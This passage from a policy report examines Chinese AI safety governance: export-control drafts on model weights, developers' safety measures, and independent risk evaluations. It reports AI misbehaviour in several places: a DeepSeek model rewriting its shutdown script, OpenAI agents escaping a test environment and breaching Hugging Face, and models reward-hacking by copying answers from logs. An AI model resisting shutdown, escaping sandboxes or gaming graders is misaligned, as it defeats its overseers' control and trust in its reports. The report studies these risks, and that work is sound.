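DeepSeek's scheme is more workable than Chen's because the company can measure it, but its lowest tier grows whenever anyone publishes a stronger model. If a competitor releases weights that can help design a pathogen, DeepSeek's policy treats a slightly weaker model as acceptable, on the theory that it adds little to the existing danger. Even if each release adds little, ten of them may leave the world worse off. DeepSeek also judges its own model, whereas Chen would give the state a say.

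### Export controls on models

The government's first concrete move on open weights came through trade policy. From June 2026 the commerce ministry, which had not signed the Interim Measures, held private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to advanced models. The planning agency was also involved, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Reuters first reported the talks on 7 July. They covered unreleased models and potentially both open and closed ones, and officials raised the idea of making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak AI technology.

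Later that month, the Financial Times reported a motive that had little to do with safety. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, which relays the report, officials wanted to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technology and star start-ups. They also discussed limits on sending training data abroad.

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's export catalogue with their Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that the catalogue bans the export of technologies on one list and requires exporters of those on a second list to go through a review. The draft would add 40 technologies to the two lists, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power.

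The additions were still a proposal in late October, with comments open until 15 November. The only duty already in force was to register, which since 16 October a company has had to do before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control. The company names the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. These details suit a contract between two firms, but it is hard to see how Moonshot would provide them for weights that anyone can download. The announcement doesn't mention that case.

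The draft is much gentler than the July reports suggested, as the commerce ministry's spokesperson made clear in a published interview.

| How AI technology reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| It is already public, through open-source release or academic papers | No control |
| A developer releases it as open source | Automatic licence, with approval more or less on request |
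| Foreigners use the model through an API, app or website | No control |
| A developer installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Control, but an automatic licence may be available |
| A developer installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Control, with an ordinary licence |
| The technology is on the prohibited list | Ban |

The prohibited list would include AI that generates and mutates malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would also include the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would go on the restricted list.

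Automatic licences for open source presumably apply only to restricted technology, since nobody can license what the catalogue prohibits. Even within that limit, the rule has an odd result if a general-purpose model is very good at finding vulnerabilities. Its developer would need a full licence to install it on one foreign customer's server, but could probably get an automatic licence to release it to everyone. An ordinary export control can work by checking the recipient, but anyone can download open weights, so the only useful check is on the model itself. The ministries have not described such a check.

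### Safety or technology

The spokesperson gave safety as the first reason for controlling AI exports, citing "inherent and derivative" risks and warning that hostile groups could use AI against critical infrastructure. The spokesperson also said the controls would keep AI under human control at all times. Xi had used almost the same phrases in Shanghai three months earlier. This is one of the quickest known cases of a ministry using the leadership's new language on AI.

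The ministry applied that language to trade, which it already supervises. An export control can keep a malware generator from a foreign gang, but it doesn't stop a Chinese gang from getting the same tool. It also does nothing about a model that its own developer can't control. The same draft restricts methods for building polysilicon plants that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year on a single line, which is plainly about industrial advantage.

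The controls therefore serve both purposes, though unevenly. The ban on malicious-code technology addresses a real frontier risk. Most of the rest lets Beijing track the loss of valuable technology and slow it if it chooses. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reads the draft as a signal that Beijing could cut off open models later. Concordia AI's October brief on the controls described them as "not the end of open weight".

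### Why laboratory leaders reported no pressure

In July, between the first press reports and the draft, leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin in Shanghai that the government was not pressing them to close their models. They described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business choice. Graylin and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the laboratories had not yet heard about the plan, officials disagreed among themselves, or the plan was narrower than a general move to closed weights.

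The first can't be true of everyone, because Reuters had named Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu as participants in the talks more than a week before the conference opened. It could be true of Moonshot or DeepSeek, which the reports did not name, or of researchers whose companies had sent lawyers to the meetings. Moonshot behaved as if it felt no pressure, uploading the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

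There are some signs of disagreement within the government. Companies reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and hurt their business abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Xi praised open source in the same month the commerce ministry was discussing restrictions. But nobody has published evidence of one agency opposing another.

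The October draft fits the third explanation best, because it leaves open release almost untouched. But it doesn't prove that the plan was already narrow in July. The ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing, and they may have persuaded it to narrow the plan, much as companies and scholars helped to soften the Interim Measures. Most likely, officials were always more worried about foreign buyers than about open release, and bargaining removed whatever threatened open release. The leaders also had a reason to sound relaxed, since much of their growth comes from customers outside China and Graylin was visiting from an American institution.

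### Chosen gaps and neglected ones

When the agencies narrowed the CAC's 2023 draft, they chose to exempt research and internal use, so a company that keeps an untested model in-house is using the rule as the agencies intended. But they made that choice when their main worry was what a chatbot might tell the public, three years before Xi asked for AI that always remains under human control. The exemption may have survived since 2023 more through inertia than by deliberate choice.

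The choice to leave open-weight models outside the rules is recent and better informed. Graham Webster concludes in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The draft supports his conclusion, since its licensing rule for open release shows that officials had considered the issue. They may be wrong about the risk, but the gap results from their choice rather than from a failure by local offices in Beijing or Zhejiang to do their jobs.

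By contrast, implementation fails when officials have a rule but do not enforce it. Examples would be a start-up running a public chatbot on Kimi K3's weights without filing or registering it, or a developer licensing a listed technology abroad without telling the commerce ministry.

The monitoring and early-warning systems Xi requested in April 2025 are harder to classify. He did not limit them to public services, yet no published rule requires developers to tell anyone when a model they use in-house has acquired a dangerous ability. No official has announced a decision to exclude such models, and no agency has taken responsibility for them. The ministries have had the directive for more than a year and a half and have not turned it into a duty for developers. The standards planned for the development stage may still do so.

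## What frontier developers do, and why

Until mid-2026, most of the safety work that Chinese frontier developers described in public was about meeting the CAC's content requirements. Since August 2026, several have gone beyond the rules, for instance by delaying a release or removing hacking material from training data.

### Work the rules require

When Zhipu (Z.ai) listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it warned investors that it had to comply with half a dozen or more AI-related regulations, some of which made it a gatekeeper against information the government considers illegal. It said it could not be sure that regulators would always find it compliant, and that a failure "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences". The New York Times quoted the filing in an article that The Star republished as *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026).

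The warning is better evidence of what Zhipu thinks it has to control than of how much the rules have hurt it, because lawyers tend to put every risk they can think of into a prospectus. In the passages the newspaper quotes, the danger is that a regulator will find fault with Zhipu, not that a model will do serious harm.

Alibaba has given the most detailed account of its safety work, in an April 2025 report written with a standards institute under MIIT. AI Safety in China summarises the report's safety chapter. During training, staff label examples according to detailed rulebooks, and the system logs their work so that bad labels can be traced. Alibaba then fine-tunes its models on datasets tailored to Chinese regulations and culture. Before release, its red team attacks the model on a platform called Moyu, which simulates real deployments. Another tool, RedChain, writes attacks automatically,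 including some that use images, switch languages or build up over several turns of conversation.

Once the model is in use, a user's question is first checked against a library of approved answers. If there is a match, the user gets that answer instead of one written by the model. If not, filters screen both the question and the model's reply. Alibaba says it adapted one of these filters from Meta's Prompt Guard and that its version blocks fewer harmless questions, which matters commercially because customers dislike pointless refusals.

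A company could use many of these tools against frontier risks. RedChain could presumably write attacks about pathogens as well as politics, if Alibaba gave it examples and hired biologists to judge the answers. But AI Safety in China found that the report dealt mostly with Chinese regulations and standards and did not discuss catastrophic risks. The methods were still largely international, and included Constitutional AI, an Anthropic technique in which a model checks its answers against written principles. Alibaba's principles were safety, appropriateness, positivity and relevance.

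ByteDance has reorganised its staff around similar work. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the new department ranks alongside Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team from 2023, and TechNode lists its tasks as finding, cleaning, generating and grading training data. This work could support safety, since the team can remove dangerous material from the data, but any developer does the same work to improve its models. TechNode's description of the department does not mention tests for frontier risks.

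Few people in the industry seem to work on those risks. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people on alignment and harm reduction. The two run an AI safety community in China and may hear about staffing from the laboratory employees who often take their courses. But they give no method for the estimate, and they are seeking donations to help fill the gap.

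Part of the reason is legal. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the New York Times that OpenAI and Alibaba face "quite different" legal requirements before deployment. A California law requires large developers to plan for a system that exceeds human control or causes many deaths, while Chinese rules focus on information and data. Alibaba therefore has a legal reason to hire more content reviewers, but not more biologists.

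### Pledges and publications

Chinese companies had already promised to do more than the law required. In December 2024 an industry alliance under CAICT published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that these commitments closely mirror the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May. The Chinese signatories promised to red-team their models for severe threats, create internal structures for safety and be open about what their models can do. The Seoul commitments also include defining the point at which a risk becomes intolerable and not deploying a model that exceeds it.

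CnAISDA, the network that represents China's AI safety institutions abroad, reissued the Chinese commitments in July 2025. The new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek did not sign it. AI Frontiers reported that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

DeepSeek's absence was a poor predictor of its later behaviour. Its December 2026 policy on releasing weights is closer to the thresholds in the Seoul text than anything Alibaba or Tencent is known to have published. Alibaba's main contribution since the first pledge is the 2025 report on content and compliance. After 23 months, Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, describing the model's abilities, risks and test results.

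*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases across the industry between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 3.6%, about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. SecurityLab, a Russian technology outlet, reports that only nine had a public risk assessment before launch. An assessment published after launch can't show that the developer considered the results before deciding to release. Many of the 857 may have been small models that hardly needed a report, but the figures still show how little the pledges had changed what developers did by September 2026.

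Chinese developers have had a domestic example to follow since July 2025, when Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. It analyses each risk by where the model is deployed, who or what poses the threat, and which ability makes the harm possible. For a biological attack, these might be a chatbot without filters, a malicious user and the ability to correct a failed laboratory procedure. A model that crosses a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, needs stronger protection and controlled deployment. The framework calls for suspending development or deployment if the model crosses a "red line", which marks a danger it treats as intolerable.

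The laboratory also used the framework to assess Chinese and foreign models, and published the results. The assessment covered subjects that Chinese evaluators had rarely studied, such as strategic deception, and used Inspect, a testing tool from Britain's AI safety institute. The foreign influence here is very clear. But the laboratory could test other organisations' models without having to delay their products, so publishing the framework was a much smaller burden for the laboratory than following it would have been for Alibaba or DeepSeek.

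### Delaying weights and removing data

Z.ai was the first of the large developers to publicly delay a major open release over concerns about hacking. In August 2026 it launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted service but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners received access in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened the safeguards.

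Z.ai had deliberately created much of the danger. It trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in simulated environments, and the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of that skill, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Z.ai's own comparison. The model also became much better at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures this, up from 24.4% for the previous version, though Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai had intended to improve the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, but its ability to turn them into attacks improved more than its designers had aimed for.

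Two weeks gives defenders only a short head start. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. Software maintainers would struggle to fix that many in a fortnight. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, let only registered organisations use their models' strongest hacking abilities. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 after it published the weights. It did not publicly say what test result would have made it cancel the release.

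Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability itself. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report from 24 October, describes how the company removed cyber-related data from the text Kimi K3.1 Pro learned from and from its practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. Moonshot kept the general coding material.

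The company compared the result with a similar version trained without these measures. On its internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the filtered model scored 81.0% and the unfiltered one 90.5%. The filtered model failed twice as often, but still did better than the previous Kimi. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That aim would still allow it to release increasingly dangerous models, as long as another developer had a more dangerous one.

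Filtering training data has an advantage for open weights because a downloader can retrain a model to drop its refusals, but has to teach it any technique it never learned. Moonshot's filter gives only partial protection, since much of hacking is ordinary programming and a skilled attacker could supply the missing examples. It should still hold up better after a download than a chatbot's content filter.

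Tencent took a similar approach eleven days later. Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, reports that the company limited cybersecurity data in training to reduce the risk of misuse. Tencent (2026) said in its announcement that the security data it did use was defensive and that it was also putting a strong emphasis on biosafety. Thorbecke describes Tencent's system card as the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. These evaluations may be more important than the data limits, because outside evaluators can catch mistakes that a company's own staff miss or would rather not report.

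In the same announcement, Tencent advertises progress towards "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI. Hy4 had optimised the training infrastructure for smaller models with the same design, a modest example of the process that Zheng Nanning, the Politburo's lecturer in 2025, warned about. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said recently that making self-improving systems safe would take international cooperation.

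### Loss of control and cheating in training

Among the companies, DeepSeek has done the most visible work on loss of control. According to Thorbecke, it commissioned an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. Thorbecke names neither the evaluator nor the result. Commissioning the test goes beyond what the filing rules require, but a company that chooses its own evaluator can also choose the questions and decide how much to publish.

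An anonymous source has claimed that DeepSeek also tests for dangerous abilities and keeps the results private. The claim is plausible, because DeepSeek can't make the comparisons its December policy requires without such tests. But the policy doesn't show that DeepSeek was already running them when the source spoke, and outsiders can't tell whether a bad result changed anything if the tests are unpublished.

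DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is better documented publicly. Concordia AI devoted part of its 15 October brief to how DeepSeek reduces the problem in agents. Reward hacking happens when a model earns its reward in training without doing the task. For example, a developer might ask a model to fix a bug and reward it when the program passes a test. If the model can find the correct fix in a log of earlier changes, it can copy that fix and learn to search for answers instead of solving problems. CMLKevin and Sun say that two-thirds of the practice environments Xiaomi published with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked answers through such logs.

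For GLM-5.3, Z.ai used AI agents to build many of the practice tasks and separate agents to grade the attempts. Z.ai built each grader without showing it the reference solution. It accepted a grader's verdicts only if the grader approved a correct solution and rejected both an unfinished one and one where the model had changed nothing. This guards against a grader that approves everything, but it may still miss a cheat that looks like a correct solution.

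Developers have a commercial reason to do this work, because a coding agent that fakes its results is a bad product. The work is also relevant to loss of control. CMLKevin and Sun argue that training on faulty tasks can encourage other dangerous tendencies, and a model that learns to deceive its grader may be harder to supervise in general. Employees told them that Chinese laboratories still put too few people on the problem. Project leaders want their senior researchers working on capabilities, and companies think slowing development would cost too much.

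### Four possible causes

A company might take a safety measure because a binding rule requires it, because the company expects such a rule, because customers or foreign governments press for it, or because foreign developers already take it. The table rates how well the public evidence supports each explanation.

| Practice | Binding rule | Expected rule | Commercial or legal pressure | Foreign example |
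|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and data screening for content | Strong | Weak | Some | Strong for methods, weak for aims |
| ByteDance's data and safety department | Some | Some | Strong | Weak |
| Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 | None | Some | Strong | Strong |
| Moonshot's removal of cyber data | None | Some | Strong | Some |
| Tencent's system card | None | Some | Some | Strong |
| DeepSeek's outside test for loss of control | None | Some | Weak | Strong |
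| Work on reward hacking | None | Weak | Strong | Some |
| Alibaba's decision to keep a stronger model closed | None | Some | Strong | Some |

Binding rules explain developers' work on content but very little else they do. Z.ai and Moonshot are both in Beijing and deal with the same cyberspace office, so comparing them is a rough test of the office's influence. Within about three months, one trained its model to be better at finding vulnerabilities and delayed releasing the weights, while the other removed hacking material from its training data. A rule, or even a quiet instruction from the office, would probably have made them behave more alike.

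Expected rules are harder to dismiss as a motive. In mid-2026 the commerce ministry discussed possible restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, up to a ban on the public release of advanced models, according to CNAS (2026). Z.ai delayed the release of its model weights within weeks of the first reports about the talks. It had good reason to show officials that it could release a powerful model carefully.

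But fear of what came up in those talks should have affected the other two participants as well. ByteDance's best-known response is a department that mostly handles data. Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek, which the reports did not name as participants, took some of the most substantial steps. These three companies may have had private conversations too, since the ministry says it consulted the main companies before it published draft export controls on 16 October.

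The publication of that draft can't have caused Moonshot's decision to cut training data, though advance word of it might have. Moonshot announced the cuts eight days after the draft appeared, but a developer has to remove data before training on it, and training a model with about three trillion parameters takes much longer than eight days. The draft would also grant licences for open releases automatically, so Moonshot would have gained little under it by weakening its model, unless officials might otherwise have classed the model as prohibited malware technology.

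Foreign pressure was more immediate. Graylin and colleagues report that text chatbots earn little in China and that a growing share of the laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of another company's model. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and trade blacklisting were "on the table". Removing hacking data gives Moonshot something to show foreign customers and officials who are deciding whether to trust it, although it doesn't answer the accusation of copying. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be looking for ways to regulate open models with strong abilities.

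Z.ai also had a commercial motive. It announced its security work alongside an offer to scan open-source projects for bugs, and promoted the model as an "open shield" for defenders. The delay therefore publicized the model's unusual skill at security work. Alibaba's motive for keeping its more powerful model closed is even less clear, because a closed model protects revenue whether or not it also prevents misuse.

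The example of foreign developers best explains the form of the new practices. American developers made system cards standard, and Z.ai's programme for security partners resembles the restricted access that American companies offer. Moonshot's phrase about the frontier of cyber capability also sounds more like the international debate on open weights than the official language of "safe and controllable" AI. The commerce ministry, by contrast, repeated Xi's wording almost exactly. This evidence is limited because companies write English announcements for foreign readers and may describe the same work differently to officials at home.

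The order in which companies took up the risks also suggests that they weren't mainly following TC260 and the CAC. TC260 has written about biological misuse and loss of control since 2024, and the CAC flagged both in September 2026. If these bodies were the main influence, companies should have worked on those risks at least as early as hacking. But Z.ai and Moonshot began with hacking, which was also what worried people abroad that summer, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had used Z.ai's previous model to help investigate, because American models refused. However, China's commerce ministry was also worried about hacking, so the order doesn't completely rule out a Chinese cause.

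Timing can't settle the matter either, because reports of the ministry's talks, Xi's speech on loss of control, the American threats and the first news of the Hugging Face breach all came within a few weeks of each other. The best reading is that companies did most of the voluntary work because of foreign customers and foreign practice, and that the Chinese rules they expected gave them a further reason. That reading would look wrong if developers that sell almost entirely inside China started publishing similar tests before any rule required them.

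### Compliance or priority

Graylin returned from Shanghai in July 2026 with the impression that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. By his account, loss of control was largely absent from their plans, and developers already found the existing rules burdensome. His account fits Zhipu's prospectus and Alibaba's 2025 report. Several people told him that American chip restrictions worsened the problem, because laboratories short of computing power will skimp on testing.

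The chip argument has some merit, though it is convenient for companies that want more chips. Moonshot could measure the effect of its filter only because it had a second version of the model for comparison, and making one uses computing power that could have gone into the next release. But more chips wouldn't necessarily fix the staffing problem that CMLKevin and Sun describe. If project leaders assign their best people to capabilities because they fear falling behind, they might use extra chips for capabilities too.

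Thorbecke wrote in December 2026 that safety was becoming harder for China's AI industry "to treat as a sideshow", though she doubted that the trend would be enough. She cites a series of measures at Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, most of which Graylin could not have seen in July. She also points to pressure from Chinese officials, including planned legislation on the full life cycle of AI. She is a columnist giving a personal view, and her list covers only companies that had measures to announce.

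The two accounts are compatible, because Graylin describes how laboratories ranked safety in July and Thorbecke describes a change that mostly came later. DeepSeek's release policy, published two days after her column, strengthens her case. But companies have publicly given up fairly little for safety so far. Z.ai gave up two weeks, and Moonshot gave up 9.5 points on one internal test while still presenting K3.1 Pro as its most capable open model of that size. Neither company is publicly known to have cancelled a release because of a safety test result.

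## Testing whether the models are safer

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent have described what they do to make their models safer, but only a test can show whether a finished model will help someone break into a computer. Chinese developers rarely publish test results. The analysis Thorbecke cites, by the American research firm SemiAnalysis, covered 857 releases from nine leading Chinese companies. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of them. For another 13, the company had apparently disclosed something, but no result that anyone could match to a particular model. Some companies may have run tests and kept the results private, but outsiders can't use those results to judge whether a model is safe.

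A finished model reflects everything its developer did, announced or not, so testing it can disprove the developer's claims. If a company says it trained a model to refuse hacking requests and the model accepts them, the training didn't work. Explaining a good result is much harder. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents gives the same refusal whether its developer was worried about the CAC, customers in Europe or the misuse of nerve agents.

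Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best, such as exploiting a software flaw. Safeguard tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, including requests designed to trick it. Propensity tests check whether a model misbehaves without being encouraged to, for example when someone is about to shut it down. The official filing test is a safeguard test, mostly for political and other forbidden content.

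### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the longest-running Chinese effort to test for frontier risks independently of the companies. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025. The platform tested models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

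In each area, a model gets a capability score for its dangerous skills and a safety score for how well it behaves. Concordia combines the two into a Risk Index, which is highest for models with high capability and low safety scores. It also identifies models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Most of these were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but only about as safe.

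Because the index depends on both scores, it can rise even when safeguards improve. Suppose, for simplicity, that the index were a model's capability multiplied by the share of harmful requests it answers. A model with a capability of 30 that answers half of them would score 15. A successor with a capability of 60 that answers only 30% of them would score 18, a fifth higher, even though it is much better at refusing.

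| Area | Rise in the highest Risk Index over the year | One of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% | The best score on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Biological risks | 38% | On one test, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions |
| Chemical risks | 17% | 30% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions |
| Loss of control | 50% | 30% of models scored below 50 on a test of honesty |

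The percentages are for the riskiest model released so far, so if one careless developer raises the figure, safer releases from the others won't lower it. Honesty is also only a proxy for loss of control. Concordia reasons that a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions, which would make it harder to supervise.

The results for individual model families are more useful for judging Chinese developers. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude had low risk indices in all four areas throughout. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in cyber, biological and chemical risks. Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risks, and xAI's Grok, an American model, had the sharpest rise in loss of control. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 against 31 ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The Chinese families all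 failed to do so, as did several foreign ones.

Tencent and DeepSeek operate under the same national rules, yet the biological risk from their models moved in opposite directions, so the rules can't explain the difference. The rules also can't easily explain why the risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax fell, since no binding Chinese rule specified a test for biological or cyber misuse.

In early 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but loss-of-control safety had stagnated, according to Concordia's first-quarter report, which AI Safety in China announced on 29 May. This may be because refusals are easier to train. A company that has taught its model to avoid thousands of political questions can use the same method for questions about pathogens. Loss of control concerns what a model does while it works, so there is no list of forbidden questions to train on.

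On 12 August Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, a far larger increase than any in the 2025 report, and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The rise is consistent with the finding about better safeguards, because capability can grow faster than refusals improve. But Concordia had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, so new tests or a new scale might account for some of the increase. Both 2026 findings describe the platform's models as a whole, so they are weak evidence about Chinese policy.

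### DeepSeek's outside evaluation

Concordia was also the outside organisation that DeepSeek hired to test V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the platform's four areas and harmful manipulation. The evaluators tested the model with and without extra guardrails, and compared it with its April version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

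V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit vulnerabilities but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA sequences. It showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long.

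The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their methods to it. The guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. They also made the model much less likely to rewrite its shutdown script, which it did 40% of the time without them.

A downloaded copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 would likewise lack much of the model's protection. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The weights carry the effects of the training but don't include the screening and monitoring systems.

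Concordia found that V4 Pro was substantially safer than the April version. Judging by the version numbers, less than four months separated the two. No binding rule on cyber, biological or chemical misuse took effect in that time, so DeepSeek must have had other reasons to improve the model. A better training method alone might explain the improvement.

DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, and Concordia presumably hopes for more such work. They agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The published results are unflattering enough to suggest these terms worked. However, Concordia had only API access, so it could measure the model's behaviour but not inspect the training behind it.

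### Political answers in Chinese and English

The effect of Chinese rules is easier to isolate in content control, because the same model may behave differently in different languages. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, and found it heavily censored in Chinese. The rate was similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Kimi was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

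Moonshot's model was strict in Chinese, the language that matters for filing, and much looser in languages that matter for foreign sales. This is the closest equivalent in AI to the factories on either side of a river monitoring station. Because the gap is within a single model from one company, differences in skill or company culture can't explain much of it.

Another possible explanation is that Chinese censors have already removed a lot of political criticism from the internet, so a model that learns from Chinese websites might pick up the official view without anyone at the company intending it. But American models learn from Chinese text too. In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and DeepSeek's repeated inaccurate Party narratives four times as often, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. This suggests that Chinese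 text isn't the only cause, but it isn't conclusive, because American developers may use less Chinese material or select it differently.

Some political control remains when users write in English. When Colville asked about Uyghur culture in English, DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models praised government policy. A model can answer every question and still promote the official position, so a study that counts only refusals will miss part of this control.

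Developers can build political control into a model or add it afterwards, and each method should leave a different pattern.

| Where the control is | On the company's own service | In downloaded weights | Across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter around the service | Blocked questions and answers | Absent | Depends on the languages the filter covers |
| Training on approved answers and refusals | Refusals and official framing | Present until someone retrains the model | Strongest in the languages of the examples |
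| The text the model first learned from | Mostly official framing | Present, and harder to remove | Probably strongest in Chinese |

The filing process pushes companies towards the second method, because officials can test the model without its filter. The advocacy group Human Rights in China, or HRIC (2026), similarly says political requirements are increasingly part of the design of AI systems. As a result, a Chinese rule about domestic services can affect a user in Brazil who downloads the weights, particularly if that user writes in Chinese.

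Training a model on answers doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge behind them. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* covers tests in which CAICT found sensitive content in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. A model can evidently work through forbidden material before giving an acceptable answer, which might satisfy an official who reads only the answers.

The clearest test would be to put the same political questions, in several languages, to a company's chatbot and to a downloaded copy of the same model. If only the chatbot refused to answer, the control would be in a filter applied to the chatbot. If both refused in Chinese but answered in English, the control would be in the model itself. Concordia's method of testing with and without guardrails would suit this comparison.

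### When a low danger score means a weaker model

CAISI has also tested how dangerous Chinese models are. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) concluded that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. It was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking ability. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's safeguards and security as mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks.

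The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test of turning vulnerabilities into attacks, and CAISI placed it ahead of GLM-5.2. But according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it didn't reach the most severe outcome on any of the 41 tasks, while the top closed models reached it on an average of 20. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks, so its low score came from a lack of skill rather than refusals, although someone who saw only the score might have credited Moonshot with caution.

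Comparing Chinese models with American ones released in the same month mixes the effects of safety policy with those of technical progress. Comparing the safeguards of GLM-5.2 with those of Opus 4.6 would be fairer, since the two have similar hacking skills. Moonshot's later comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered version also avoids the problem, but few developers will pay for a second model.

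These evaluations also go out of date quickly. NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, has since added an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August. Z.ai reports that this model did far better on ExploitBench than Kimi K3, so a finding that open-weight Chinese models were too weak to be very dangerous would have held for about a month.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

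The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades the companies themselves. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts judged nine developers on 37 indicators. One of the experts was Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The table gives the overall grade and four of the six category grades for seven of the companies.

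| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Meta | D+ | D- | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba | D- | C- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F |

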